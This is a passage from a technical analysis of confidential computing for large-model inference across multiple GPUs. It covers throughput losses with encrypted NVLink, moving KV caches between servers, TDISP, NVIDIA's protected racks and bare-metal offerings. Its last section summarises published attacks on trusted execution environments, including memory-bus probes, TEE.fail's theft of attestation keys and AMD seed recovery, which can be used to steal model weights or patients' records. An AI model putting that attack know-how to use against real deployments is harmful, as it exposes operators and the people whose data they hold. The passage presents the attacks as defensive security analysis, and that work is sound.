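Asad and Grunseid's own data suggest that some servers avoid the delay altogether. They ran MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 62 layers, on eight B200s. Tensor parallelism should require about 124 all-reduces per token, so the delay would add 1.2 to 1.9 milliseconds to each token. With one user and protection off, the server produced 172.7 tokens per second, or one every 5.8 milliseconds, so the delay should have cut throughput by 18% to 24%. But with protection on, it produced 176.7 tokens per second, a difference within the noise.

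The delay may come from launching each exchange separately. A protected launch on one B200 takes about 12 microseconds longer, close to the 10.8 microseconds that Asad and Grunseid measured for a small write. Their MiniMax server avoided most separate launches by using CUDA graphs, and it ran its own all-reduce code instead of NCCL's. Protection also slows launches on Hopper, which would explain why both generations show a delay. Timing the same all-reduce inside and outside a CUDA graph on both generations would test this explanation.

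Until then, it is reasonable to warn that an engine that starts its exchanges one at a time may face a delay of 1.6 to 2.4 milliseconds per token, though not every confidential server has to incur this delay.

### How much does losing multicast cost?

Confidential mode also rules out all-reduce methods that rely on multicast, such as MultiShot. With eight GPUs, MultiShot needs two communication steps, while ring all-reduce needs 14, according to NVIDIA's *3x Faster AllReduce with NVSwitch and TensorRT-LLM MultiShot*.

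But engines have other ways to avoid the ring. In a one-shot all-reduce, every GPU sends its data directly to all the others, and each adds up what it receives. Shen and colleagues found that multicast could be slightly slower than the one-shot method for small messages among a few GPUs. Multicast's advantage grew with the number of GPUs and the message size, so a rack of 72 GPUs could lose more speed without it than a server with eight.

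A test on a video model also found little benefit from letting the switch do the adding. *Runway Characters* (2026) describes a model split across three GPUs, with 240 all-reduces per step. Each all-reduce and the matrix multiplication before it together took 208 microseconds, or about 50 milliseconds per step. Adding in the switch saved 0.4 milliseconds per step, less than 1%.

Both tests ran without protection. None of the three confidential-mode studies isolates the effect of multicast, because turning on confidential mode also changes other things. The indirect slowdown may be larger than the direct one. Verma and Drean point out that an engine may disable a whole optimized routine because one small part of it uses multicast. NVIDIA's changes to SGLang avoid this for one such routine.

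The missing feature can also cause a comparison to understate the performance loss. NVIDIA's baseline for Qwen3.5-397B left off SGLang's symmetric-memory option, which lets NCCL use faster all-reduce routines, some of which use multicast. An operator who normally turns this option on might therefore lose more performance than NVIDIA's figures indicate.

Multi-GPU Hopper loses less speed than Blackwell. Verma and Drean also attribute this difference to multicast, since Hopper's switches may handle plaintext. But Hopper's Protected PCIe mode lacks multicast too, so the difference must have another cause.

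### What happened when researchers split real models

The table gives losses from normal throughput. "Repaired" means that the engine had the readback and other changes for confidential mode.

| Model and split | Hardware | Engine | Workload | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7, tensor parallelism across 8 | B200 | Repaired SGLang | 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out | 2.8% and 3.6% |
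| MiniMax-M2.7, tensor parallelism across 4 | B200 | Repaired SGLang | 1,024 in, 2,048 out | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, attention split across 2, experts across 4 | B200 | Repaired SGLang | 4k–32k in, 256 out | 9.0–14.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, no tensor parallelism, experts across 8 | B200 | Repaired SGLang | 4k–32k in, 256 out | 11.1% falling to 1.9% |
| Kimi K2.6, tensor parallelism across 8 | B300 | Unmodified vLLM | 1–128 requests at once | 32–57% |
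| Kimi K2.6, tensor parallelism across 4 | B300 | Unmodified vLLM | 1–128 requests at once | 27–41% |

Differences of a few percentage points mean little in most of these tests. Asad and Grunseid measured the same MiniMax setting in two separate sweeps, with one run in each mode, and got losses of 4.8% and 1.1%. They then ran it five times in each mode, in two sessions, and the medians gave losses of 3.6% and 2.8%. An early test showed a 16% loss for a workload that really lost 2%, because they had not restarted the machine and earlier programs had left the GPU in a bad state.

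**Width.** The 1.5% loss on four GPUs is also a median of five runs. Asad and Grunseid say that halving the width of the split halves the loss, because fewer GPUs take part in each all-reduce. It is believable that a narrower split loses less, but individual runs varied by up to 2%, so the exact ratio is uncertain. The number of all-reduces doesn't change, but in a ring each one takes 6 rounds on four GPUs instead of 14 on eight. Each GPU also does more work between exchanges, so any fixed delay takes up a smaller share of the step.

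The raw speeds are a stronger reason to choose the narrower split. With 32 conversations, the confidential four-GPU server produced 2,420 tokens per second, about 96% as many as the eight-GPU one. Two four-GPU copies with 32 conversations each should therefore produce about 4,840. The eight-GPU split produced 3,943 with 64 conversations, so two copies would produce about 23% more from the same hardware. Even without confidential mode, two copies would have been the better choice for this workload.

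Kimi K2.6 lost far more, but NVLink is only part of the reason, since unmodified vLLM already loses up to 28% on one B300. Using several GPUs also slows launches on Blackwell. Asad and Grunseid measured about 31 microseconds per launch with eight GPUs, compared with an extra 12 on one. Verma and Drean also found that launch overhead doubled when they moved from one Blackwell GPU to several, though not on Hopper, and they have no explanation for the increase.

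| Requests at once | Throughput kept on 4 GPUs | Throughput kept on 8 GPUs | Normal advantage that 8 GPUs need to stay ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 46% | 28% |
| 4 | 64% | 43% | 49% |
| 128 | 73% | 68% | 7% |

The last column is the first percentage divided by the second. With one request, eight GPUs remain faster than four under protection only if they are at least 28% faster without it. An operator can measure that advantage on an ordinary server before paying for confidential hardware. The percentages are approximate, since another table in Verma and Drean's post gives 52% for light loads on eight GPUs instead of 46% and 43%.

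More users reduced the loss for Kimi but increased it for MiniMax. On eight GPUs, MiniMax had no measurable loss with up to 8 conversations, but lost 3.4% with 16 and 5.4% with 64 or 128. Kimi's unmodified engine had a large fixed overhead per step, which larger batches spread over more users. The repairs had removed most of that overhead from the MiniMax server, leaving a smaller overhead that grew with traffic and then levelled off. Advice to use large batches therefore applies mainly to engines without the repairs.

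### Prompt length and answer length

MiniMax lost much more speed when its answers were short. Asad and Grunseid attribute this to the encrypted all-reduces during prefill, because a longer answer spreads the time they take over more tokens. We can check this explanation with their throughput figures. If 32 conversations are always in progress, a request takes 32 × answer length ÷ throughput. The table uses this formula for prompts of 1,024 tokens.

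| Answer length | Throughput loss | Extra time per request |
|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 14.4% | 0.81 seconds |
| 512 tokens | 10.1% | 0.80 seconds |
| 1,024 tokens | 7.0% | 0.97 seconds |
| 2,048 tokens, five-run medians | 2.8% and 3.6% | 0.73 and 0.95 seconds |

Confidential mode added roughly 0.8 seconds to each request, whatever the length of the answer. Asad and Grunseid are therefore right that a fixed delay makes up a smaller share of the total time for longer answers. The constant delay also means that decode slowed very little, because even an extra 1.2 milliseconds per step would have added 2.5 seconds to a 2,048-token answer.

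However, encrypted prefill traffic seems too small to explain the 0.8 seconds. The model represents each token with 3,072 numbers, so each of the eight GPUs sends about 1.4 GB for a 1,024-token prompt. At the all-reduce speeds in the first table, protection would add about 1.4 milliseconds per prefill, or 44 milliseconds over the roughly 32 prefills that share the server, including the request's own. An extra 10 to 15 microseconds for each all-reduce would add another 40 to 60 milliseconds. Most of the 0.8 seconds must come from something else, perhaps CPU work for each new request.

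Results at different prompt lengths support the same conclusion. The slowdown was 0.6 seconds per request with 512 tokens in and 512 out, and 0.55 seconds with a prompt eight times as long and 1,024 tokens out. If encrypted prefill traffic were the main cause, the slowdown should have been far larger with the longer prompt.

Longer prompts did show a difference between splits. In the next comparison, all answers had 256 tokens, and Asad and Grunseid turned off the overlap between steps.

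| Prompt | MiniMax-M2.7, attention split across 2 GPUs | Qwen3.5-397B, attention not split |
|---|---|---|
| 4k tokens | 9.0%, or 0.7 seconds per request | 11.1%, or 1.2 seconds |
| 8k tokens | 12.6%, or 1.3 seconds | 8.3%, or 1.1 seconds |
| 16k tokens | 11.4%, or 1.5 seconds | 2.2%, or 0.5 seconds |
| 32k tokens | 14.5%, or 3.1 seconds | 1.9%, or 0.8 seconds |

With tensor parallelism, the extra time grew as the prompt got longer, as expected if attention all-reduces were slower. Without it, the extra time stayed at about a second or less while requests took much longer overall, so the percentage overhead fell. This is reasonable evidence for not splitting attention across GPUs when prompts are long. But the comparison is between two different models on different numbers of GPUs, mostly with single runs. A proper test would split the same model both ways.

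Tensor parallelism does not always reduce performance with long prompts either. MiniMax split across eight GPUs lost no measurable performance in a test with 32k-token prompts, 2,048-token answers, 16 conversations and SGLang's normal scheduling. The hospital's 10,000-token record with a 500-token summary falls between these cases, so the hospital's provider should test that combination directly.

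### Did MiniMax-M2.7 need several GPUs?

The smallest multi-GPU losses come from a model that could probably have run on one. NVIDIA's *MiniMax-M2.7-NVFP4* (2026) gives the model 230 billion parameters and puts the 4-bit version at about 1.65 times smaller than the 8-bit one:

230 GB ÷ 1.65 = about 139 GB

This and the 0.7 GB reserved for confidential mode leave about 43 GB of a B200's 183 GB for the KV cache and working space. The main test used 32 conversations of up to 3,072 tokens each, or at most 98,304 tokens in total. These would fit if the model needed less than about 430 KB per token, including working space. Mistral Large 4, a much bigger model, needs 81 KiB per token. Much longer conversations, or many more of them, would not fit.

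The 1.5% and 3% figures are therefore good evidence that a repaired engine can use encrypted NVLink with little loss, but weaker evidence about the largest models, which have to be split and exchange more data per token. Qwen3.5-397B is a better guide because its 8-bit weights need at least three B200s. It lost 1.0% to 7.5% in NVIDIA's tests and 1.9% to 11.1% in Asad and Grunseid's. No equivalent results exist for Kimi K2.6 on a fully repaired engine, and its losses on vLLM would be a poor way to predict them.

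### Choosing a split

It makes sense to fix the engine before choosing how to split the model, because the losses on unmodified vLLM are much larger than any difference between four GPUs and eight. Once the engine has CUDA graphs, a repaired readback and an all-reduce that works without multicast, the following rules are reasonable starting points.

- If the weights and the cache fit on one GPU, run a separate copy on each GPU. This avoids NVLink traffic entirely. It works when there are enough requests to keep all the copies busy and one GPU answers each user quickly enough. On Hopper, it also avoids having to trust unencrypted NVLink.
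- If the model doesn't fit, use the smallest group of GPUs that holds the weights and the expected cache, then add copies. Two groups of four will usually serve more people than one group of eight, provided that the smaller groups have room for enough conversations. A customer can run both groups inside one eight-GPU VM, so this does not depend on the operator offering partitions.
- For a few users who need fast answers, use a wider tensor-parallel split only if it is still faster in confidential mode. With unmodified vLLM and one request, Kimi K2.6 would need a normal advantage of at least 28% to justify eight GPUs over four.
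- For a mixture-of-experts model with long prompts and short answers, try keeping attention whole on each GPU and spreading only the experts. Each GPU then needs room for a full copy of the attention weights, and there must be enough conversations to share among the GPUs. With few users, test this carefully, because Asad and Grunseid expect the delay on small writes to slow the messages that carry tokens to the experts.
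- Consider pipeline parallelism when the connection is slow and many requests can keep every stage busy. Eight GPUs need only seven transfers per token. Asad and Grunseid say this costs essentially nothing in confidential mode, but none of the configurations they list uses it.

In the desktop tests, pipeline parallelism was faster when a small all-reduce took 143 microseconds, and tensor parallelism was faster when it took 27. A confidential all-reduce over NVLink should take about 17 to 25 microseconds even with the full delay, which favours tensor parallelism inside a server. But data-centre GPUs finish each layer sooner, so the same delay takes up a larger share of their running time, and pipeline parallelism will become faster at a different all-reduce time than in the desktop tests.

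## Can the boundary extend across servers and racks?

The largest models need more than one server. Kimi K3's files are too big for eight B200s, so Lambda and Umans each run it on two servers. The busiest services also need multiple servers, to run many copies of their models. OpenAI runs some of ChatGPT's inference at Google Cloud on racks of 72 GPUs, according to NVIDIA. Separate copies are fairly easy to protect, because each server can have its own boundary and the servers have nothing to exchange. Protection is harder when one model spans two servers, or when a request moves from one server to another partway through.

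Requests move between machines because many operators run prefill and decode on different ones. If the same GPUs do both, a long new prompt can delay answers other users are already receiving. Separating the two phases avoids this and lets the operator buy the right amount of hardware for each. But the KV cache must then move from the prefill server to the decode server.

### Moving a KV cache between servers

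Suppose server A has processed the hospital's 10,000-token record with Kimi K2.6, and server B will generate the summary. At 70,272 bytes per token, the cache takes up 0.70 GB. Normally, server A's network card reads the cache directly from GPU memory, and server B's card writes it directly into its own GPU's memory. NVIDIA calls this GPUDirect RDMA (remote direct memory access).

Confidential mode blocks it on the B200, as Asad and Grunseid report. The network card is outside the boundary, so the data has to pass through both CPUs. The confidential VM on server A must first attest the one on server B and agree on a key with it, because the operator's scheduler chose server B and could have chosen an unprotected machine. The cache then takes this route:

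1. GPU A encrypts the cache and places it in server A's bounce buffer.
2. CPU A decrypts it into the VM's private memory.
3. CPU A encrypts it again with the key that the two VMs share, and the network card sends it.
4. CPU B decrypts it into its own VM's private memory.
5. CPU B encrypts it with GPU B's session key and places it in another bounce buffer.
6. GPU B fetches the cache and decrypts it.

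Server A cannot forward the data as GPU A encrypted it, because only server A's VM has the key. Asad and Grunseid describe the path as running from GPU A to server A's CPU, then to the other server's CPU and its GPU. The network encryption in steps 3 and 4 follows from treating the network as untrusted.

Asad and Grunseid did not measure such a transfer end to end, so the times below are calculated for one GPU at each end, a network card that carries 50 GB/s, and one CPU core per server for network encryption. The other speeds come from their tests: 10.7 GB/s out of a B200, 10.2 GB/s into one, and at most 13.9 GB/s for encryption on one core.

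| Stage | Hospital's record, 0.70 GB | Full-length conversation, 18.4 GB |
|---|---|---|
| GPU A to CPU A | 0.07 s | 1.7 s |
| Encryption for the network | 0.05 s | 1.3 s |
| Network | 0.01 s | 0.4 s |
| Decryption on arrival | 0.05 s | 1.3 s |
| CPU B to GPU B | 0.07 s | 1.8 s |
| Total, one stage after another | 0.25 s | 6.5 s |
| Total, if all stages overlap perfectly | 0.07 s | 1.8 s |
| Direct transfer without protection | 0.01 s | 0.4 s |

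A hospital clerk would hardly notice a quarter-second wait before the summary starts, but would notice six seconds. Server A could shorten the wait by sending each layer's cache while the GPU works on the next layer, although the blocked copies that slow decode might also interfere with this overlap. Using more GPUs should help too, since each has its own encrypted session. Eight GPUs in server B could each receive an eighth of the cache and then share the pieces over NVLink, which would cut the last stage for the 18.4 GB cache from 1.8 seconds to about 0.2.

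The protected link should be able to carry enough data for a busy server, at least with a compact cache like this one. At 10.2 GB/s, it can deliver the cache for about 145,000 tokens per second. NVIDIA puts a Blackwell GPU's peak at 10 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second. Kimi K2.6 needs at least 64 billion operations per token, two for each parameter it uses, so a GPU at that peak could prefill at most about 156,000 tokens per second, and real engines run well below the peak. The main drawbacks of separating prefill from decode are therefore likely to be the delay and the CPU time, rather than a reduction in how many requests the server can handle.

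When the model itself is split between servers, the added delay depends on how it is split. With expert parallelism, Kimi K3's 92 expert layers need 184 exchanges per decode step. A tiny protected copy from a B300 takes about 40 microseconds. If a copy into a GPU takes as long, each exchange adds 80 microseconds, and each step takes about 15 milliseconds longer, not counting network time. A pipeline with one boundary between two servers would add only about 0.1 milliseconds. In confidential mode, Lambda's setup, which uses a pipeline between its servers, would therefore suit decode much better than Umans', which spreads the experts across both servers.

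Some operators also want to keep caches in shared storage, so that any server can resume a conversation. In January 2026, NVIDIA announced a storage platform for this purpose that uses its BlueField-4 processors to share and reuse caches across a data centre (insideHPC, *NVIDIA Releases Details on Next-Gen Vera Rubin AI Platform*, 2026). If the storage is outside the boundary, the VM has to encrypt the hospital's cache before saving it, and the key service must give the key only to other attested VMs.

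### Giving devices direct access to the VM

TDISP removes the need for bounce buffers by letting a device that the VM has checked and accepted use the VM's private memory. It works with a second standard, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), which encrypts PCIe traffic in hardware. In outline, the sequence is:

1. Trusted firmware on the CPU opens an SPDM session with the device and collects its certificates and measurements.
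2. The firmware uses that session to load matching keys into the device and the CPU's PCIe port. The hardware at each end can now encrypt traffic and detect tampering.
3. The host assigns the device to the VM, and the firmware tells the device to lock its settings. If anyone changes a locked setting later, the device enters an error state and stops accessing the VM's private data.
4. The VM examines the certificates, the measurements and a report on the locked interface.
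5. If the VM accepts them, the device starts work, and the CPU lets it read and write the VM's private memory.

The lock has to come before the VM's check. Otherwise the host could present safe settings and change them a moment later.

Direct transfers between servers require TDISP on the GPU and also a network card inside the boundary, with a protected path to the GPU.

| Component | What it must support | What happens without it |
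|---|---|---|
| GPU | TDISP and IDE, with suitable firmware and a suitable driver | The VM keeps using bounce buffers |
| CPU | TDISP and IDE, which Intel provides through TDX Connect and AMD through SEV-TIO | The GPU cannot access private memory |
| PCIe switch, if there is one | Forwarding IDE traffic without decrypting it | The encrypted path stops at the switch |
| Network card | TDISP and IDE of its own | Caches still pass through CPU memory on their way to another server |
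| Host and VM operating systems | Assigning, locking and accepting the device | The hardware features go unused |

An August 2025 white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur lists TDISP as an option for Blackwell but elsewhere places it "in the future". In NVIDIA's release notes from that month, the B200's confidential mode used a bounce buffer. Asad and Grunseid wrote in June 2026 that hardware and driver support for TDISP was still not shipping for their Intel Xeon 6 and B200 server. GPU support alone is not enough, so a buyer in late 2026 should plan for bounce buffers unless the provider can name a supported combination of CPU, GPU driver, network card and operating system.

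### Vera Rubin's protected rack

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 takes another approach by putting more GPUs behind the same protected links. The rack has 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, and NVIDIA describes them and their interconnects as a "unified security domain". If this works as described, a model that now needs two or more servers could run inside one boundary without sending its activations through a network card.

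Each Rubin GPU can exchange 3.6 TB/s over NVLink, counting both directions. At half that rate, an 18.4 GB cache could move from a prefill GPU to a decode GPU in the same rack in about 10 milliseconds, compared with at least 1.8 seconds on the route between two B200s. The Vera CPU also connects to its GPUs over a 1.8 TB/s chip-to-chip link and can have up to 1.5 TB of memory. A server could store inactive conversations in that memory and restore them quickly, if protection does not slow this link as it slows PCIe on Blackwell.

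These are hardware specifications, and the public evidence for the protected rack is much thinner than for an eight-GPU server.

| Evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| January 2026 launch | NVIDIA called this the first rack-scale platform with its confidential computing, covering CPUs, GPUs and NVLink |
| NVIDIA's technical description | The Vera CPU supports confidential computing, including across several CPU sockets |
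| May 2026 production announcement | Manufacturers were increasing production of the racks |
| Support list for Confidential Containers | Hopper servers, the B200 and the RTX Pro 6000, with no 72-GPU rack |
| The three performance studies from 2026 | Measurements of up to eight GPUs in one server |

CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported at the launch that partners would offer systems from the second half of the year, and NVIDIA (2026) announced on May 31 that the platform was moving into full production. Neither date shows when a customer could turn on protection for a whole rack. The support list comes from NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*. Version 1.1.0 of the same software added the B300, which is also a single-server product. NVIDIA may support the rack through other software, but the hardware announcement does not show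 that Kubernetes customers can protect a rack with this release.

VentureBeat goes further than NVIDIA's product page, reporting that the rack "encrypts every bus" and that security leaders can rely on cryptographic verification instead of a cloud provider's contractual promises. Encrypting every link would be an improvement, but verification also depends on attesting the rack as one system, which NVIDIA's engineers still described as difficult in June 2026.

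A single boundary around the rack would have to cover 36 CPUs spread across many compute trays, each running its own operating system. The software on one tray therefore has to determine which GPUs and software on the other trays it can trust. NVIDIA's product page does not explain how the software does this. A customer should ask whether a protected group can span all 72 GPUs, which software issues its keys, and what stops the operator from adding a tray to the group.

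### What replaces the VM on bare metal?

On October 21, 2026, NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). A bare-metal server runs the customer's operating system directly on the hardware, without a hypervisor from the provider. NVIDIA aims the product at developers of frontier models who want to manage their own software on dedicated servers in somebody else's data centre.

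With a confidential VM, the provider's hypervisor runs on the machine, but the CPU blocks it from accessing the customer's memory. On bare metal, the provider has no hypervisor or host operating system on the machine. The whole server becomes the protected unit, and attestation has to establish that it started with the customer's software and approved firmware. Sina lists hardware isolation, cryptographic attestation and access control as the protections, but does not explain how they fit together.

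A provider can still have considerable control over a server that runs no hypervisor. For example, Lambda lets customers of its Bare Metal Instances, a separate product, attest the software through the server's TPM, but Lambda operates the management controller, which monitors the hardware and controls how the machine boots. The servers also contain BlueField processors that the customer's operating system cannot access. A confidential version has to prevent such components from reading memory or changing the software after attestation. Otherwise, the customer has to trust them too.

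The new product also changes who is inside the boundary. NVIDIA writes that AI labs and model owners "operate and verify the environment themselves", which keeps the infrastructure provider outside. This protects both the weights and the hospital's record from the cloud provider. But the model owner now controls the operating system, so it could read the record unless its design prevents this. The hospital would need evidence about the software on the server and assurance that the model owner's administrators cannot log in or replace that software. Cohere, which excludes itself from the trusted parties in its encrypted hosting service, plans to add Confidential Bare Metal to its Model Vault service. Its customers should ask whether the same exclusion will apply there.

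### Racks with Grace CPUs

Bare metal probably explains an apparent contradiction in NVIDIA's announcements about its older racks. The Grace Blackwell NVL72 pairs Blackwell GPUs, which can encrypt NVLink, with Grace CPUs. NVIDIA's comparison of the two processors lists confidential computing as supported on Vera and "NA" on Grace. A rack with Grace CPUs should therefore be unable to run a confidential VM of the kind TDX provides.

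Yet the October announcement extended NVIDIA Confidential Computing to Grace Blackwell NVL72, and Google Cloud is adding support on its A4X Max machines, which use the GB300 version. Sina does not specify which of NVIDIA's three deployment options works on these racks. Confidential Bare Metal is the most likely option, because it does not need the CPU to isolate a VM from a hypervisor.

If so, buyers should not expect the same protection as on Vera Rubin. Prompts and weights pass through CPU memory on their way to the GPU, and without a confidential-computing feature in the CPU, that memory may be unencrypted. Someone who could tap the memory or attach a device that reads it might bypass the GPUs' protection. Sina reports that the product protects models and data in memory, so NVIDIA may have a way to prevent this, but buyers should ask what it is. The October announcement also covers Rubin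 NVL8 servers with x86 CPUs. These are a more familiar case because Intel and AMD both make x86 processors that support confidential VMs.

### Open alternatives to NVIDIA's links

According to VentureBeat, AMD relies on the open standards UALink and Ultra Ethernet to build larger systems. UALink connects accelerators within a large group, much as NVLink does, while Ultra Ethernet connects many servers. Both specifications define encryption, but some products may not implement it, and a cloud provider may not have turned it on.

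UALink traffic starts and ends at the accelerators, so encrypting it there can hide data from the switches, as NVLink encryption does on Blackwell. Ultra Ethernet instead encrypts traffic between network endpoints. If the network card does the encrypting, the cache crosses the PCIe link from the GPU and reaches the card unencrypted. An operator could close this gap by using TDISP to bring the GPU and the card into the VM's boundary and encrypting the PCIe link between them. Otherwise, the VM has to encrypt the cache before it reaches the card, as in the route between servers A and B.

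Open standards would let outside researchers study how the devices agree on keys, which they cannot do from NVIDIA's public description of NVLink. They would still have to examine the firmware and test real products, because a product can implement a sound specification incorrectly.

### When one device fails

A larger boundary has more parts that can fail. If a model uses tensor parallelism across eight GPUs and one stops, the other seven cannot complete the next all-reduce, so the whole group has to stop. A 72-GPU group has nine times as many GPUs that can fail, so an operator may prefer several smaller groups inside a rack.

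Failed switches are easier to work around. An NVLink rack keeps running at reduced bandwidth after losing one switch tray, according to the release notes for NVIDIA's version 580 data-centre driver. In a confidential rack, the replacement tray needs checking before it joins the fabric, particularly if any traffic is unencrypted. The "zero downtime" maintenance NVIDIA advertises for Vera Rubin will therefore need a way to renew the evidence without stopping the model.

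Replacing a GPU takes longer because the new one has none of the old one's keys or data. The group has to load the missing weights and rebuild the lost part of the cache. The VM can restore the cache from a copy stored elsewhere only if it encrypted that copy with a separate storage key that the key service can release again. Otherwise the server has to process the hospital's record from the beginning.

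Operators may also want to move a healthy GPU from one partition to another. By default, the driver requires a reset first. The release notes introduce a "Trusted NVLink Partition Mode", apparently to avoid that reset. The default is the better choice when the GPU moves between customers who do not trust each other, because resetting a confidential GPU wipes its memory and destroys its keys.

### Changing keys across a group

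If every pair of GPUs in a 72-GPU rack had its own key, each GPU would need 71 keys and the rack would need 2,556. A single shared key would be much simpler to distribute, but one compromised GPU could then expose the whole rack's traffic. To avoid reusing counter values under a shared key, each GPU could start every value with its own ID number.

The choice between pairwise keys and a shared key also matters when a GPU leaves. With pairwise keys, the remaining 71 GPUs delete the keys they shared with it. With a shared key, all 71 need a new one, because the departing GPU could still decrypt their messages with the old one.

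Replacing a shared key during inference takes coordination. If GPU 1 starts using the new key before GPU 2 has it, GPU 2 rejects the message and the all-reduce stalls. A safe procedure would first deliver the new key to every GPU while they continue to send with the old one. Once all have confirmed receipt, the senders switch. The receivers accept both keys until the last old messages have arrived, then delete the old key. A GPU that fails partway through must not rejoin with the old key, so the software managing the group has to exclude it or start again.

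According to its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA did not yet support key rotation even for a single B200 in confidential mode. In a large service, restarting the VM to get new keys would interrupt everyone using that group of GPUs. Before committing to a protected rack, an operator should find out whether its NVLink keys can change while a model is running, and what happens to the other 71 GPUs if one GPU misses the change.

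## What can still leak or be attacked?

Even if the hospital's server passes every check and encrypts every link, an attacker may learn something from how the protected machine behaves, or bypass it altogether. The danger depends on what the attacker controls, which could be the host's software, the physical server, a neighbouring GPU, or one of the GPUs running the model.

### A hostile host

The host can see the shared memory that carries traffic between the confidential VM and a GPU. Gu and colleagues studied what the host could learn from this traffic with a single H100, and sorted the traffic into six kinds.

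| Traffic | What the host can see or change | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Driver commands to the GSP | Most of the information about each command, though not its contents, and the pointers that mark places in the queue | The host can follow the driver's activity, and might reorder, repeat or skip commands |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | How long each one takes | The time hints at the size |
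| Reports of memory faults | A pointer that moves with each new fault | Low risk, because faults are rare |
| Unified memory, which gives CPU and GPU one address space | The queue for the SEC2 processor | The host might point SEC2 at other commands, but SEC2 checks their signatures |
| Memory wiping | The commands, and the signal that a wipe has finished | The host can see wipes happen and might fake the signal |
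| CUDA programs and their data | Unknown, because the software is closed | Unknown |

Gu and colleagues describe the results as exposed activity and a partial loss of integrity, not as a way to read the hospital's record. The fake signal sounds the most serious because the driver might treat some GPU memory as wiped when it was not. Even then, the firewall blocks the host from that memory, and the GPU wipes everything at its next reset.

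The timing leak is also modest. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer. These transfers carry management data rather than prompts. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommend encrypting the exposed fields and making transfer times constant.

The host can learn the record's length more directly, because AES-GCM doesn't change the length of what it encrypts. A 40 KB record takes up about 40 KB in the bounce buffer. The host can also estimate the summary's length by counting readbacks during decode. If the hospital's request is the only one running, 500 readbacks suggest a summary of about 500 tokens. Other users' requests would make this count less reliable, but if the VM streams each answer as it is generated, the network traffic still reveals the length. Sending the whole summary at once, padded to a standard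 size, would hide it.

Gu and colleagues discuss larger systems only in theory. A VM with eight GPUs presumably has eight sets of these channels, and the host could compare them to learn how the operator split the model, which the operator usually knows anyway. In a pipeline, activity would move from one GPU to the next, while under tensor parallelism all eight would work at once.

Breaking into the VM would be far worse, because the VM's driver holds the session keys for every GPU. Gu and colleagues cite 12 studies that found flaws in SEV-SNP or TDX. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, describes one such attack, BadAML. It exploits the tables in which a host describes its hardware to the VM. These tables can contain small programs, which the VM's kernel runs with access to private memory. A verifier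 can catch a malicious table only if the VM's measurements cover the tables and somebody publishes the correct values. According to the post, Google Cloud publishes no signed values for these tables.

### Someone who can open the server

A person with access to the server can put a probe between a CPU memory module and the processor. Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that such a probe can reveal which memory addresses an enclave uses, even when the data is encrypted. Earlier estimates put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

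In 2025, researchers made these attacks much cheaper and more powerful. WireTap and TEE.fail capture encrypted data on its way to memory. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, redirects memory accesses instead. TEE.fail, which Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Poster*, was the first of the three to work on the DDR5 memory in current servers.

| Attack | Target | Cost of equipment | Result |
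|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | SGX with older DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | A key that signs forged SGX reports |
| Battering RAM | SGX with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Reading and writing of protected memory |
| TEE.fail | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | A key that signs forged SGX and TDX reports, and signing keys from inside an AMD confidential VM |

WireTap and TEE.fail work because these processors encrypt memory deterministically. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repeated values without the key. The bounce buffer doesn't have this weakness, because its counter makes every encrypted copy look different. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's earlier SGX design for personal computers didn't have it either, but could protect only 512 MB. Intel changed the method to protect up to 1 TB.

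The TEE.fail attack requires both the probe and control of the host's software, which a dishonest operator has. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists Xeon 6 processors among the affected platforms. Asad and Grunseid's B200 server used Xeon 6, so buying the newest GPUs doesn't avoid the problem.

These attacks don't read HBM, but they can expose whatever the VM keeps in CPU memory, including any KV cache the server has moved there, the hospital's record before it reaches the GPU, and the keys for the PCIe traffic.

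### How one stolen CPU key defeats healthy GPUs

In TEE.fail's most damaging result, Chuang and colleagues stole an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. They then ran a language-model interface and a programming notebook without any TEE protection, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation with the borrowed GPU report mentioned earlier.

For the eight-GPU server described earlier, the consequences would be as follows.

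- An attacker who can sign quotes can vouch for any program, so the key service encrypts the weight key to the attacker. The attacker gets the entire model without touching a protected GPU.
- If the operator directs the hospital to this fake VM, the hospital encrypts its record to the attacker too.

The GPU's firewall and NVLink encryption never come into play, because the data goes somewhere else.

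If the key service accepts any up-to-date Intel CPU, the attacker can buy one and steal its key at home, without access to the server that the hospital meant to use. A list of approved CPUs would reduce this risk considerably. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing such lists or checks on a machine's location.

On at least one generation of AMD processors, an attacker can get the same power through software alone. AMD's chips derive their signing keys by hashing a secret seed many times. Old firmware receives a value from further along this chain, so it cannot work backwards to the key for newer firmware. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) recovered the seed from EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP, and could then forge reports for any firmware version.

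Shen and Qin demonstrated their attack only on Milan chips. It requires only control of the host. The attack exploits old firmware, which the host can reinstall after an update, so a report of fully updated firmware is no longer reliable on these chips. A cautious key service should refuse that generation altogether.

### Do physical attacks belong in the threat model?

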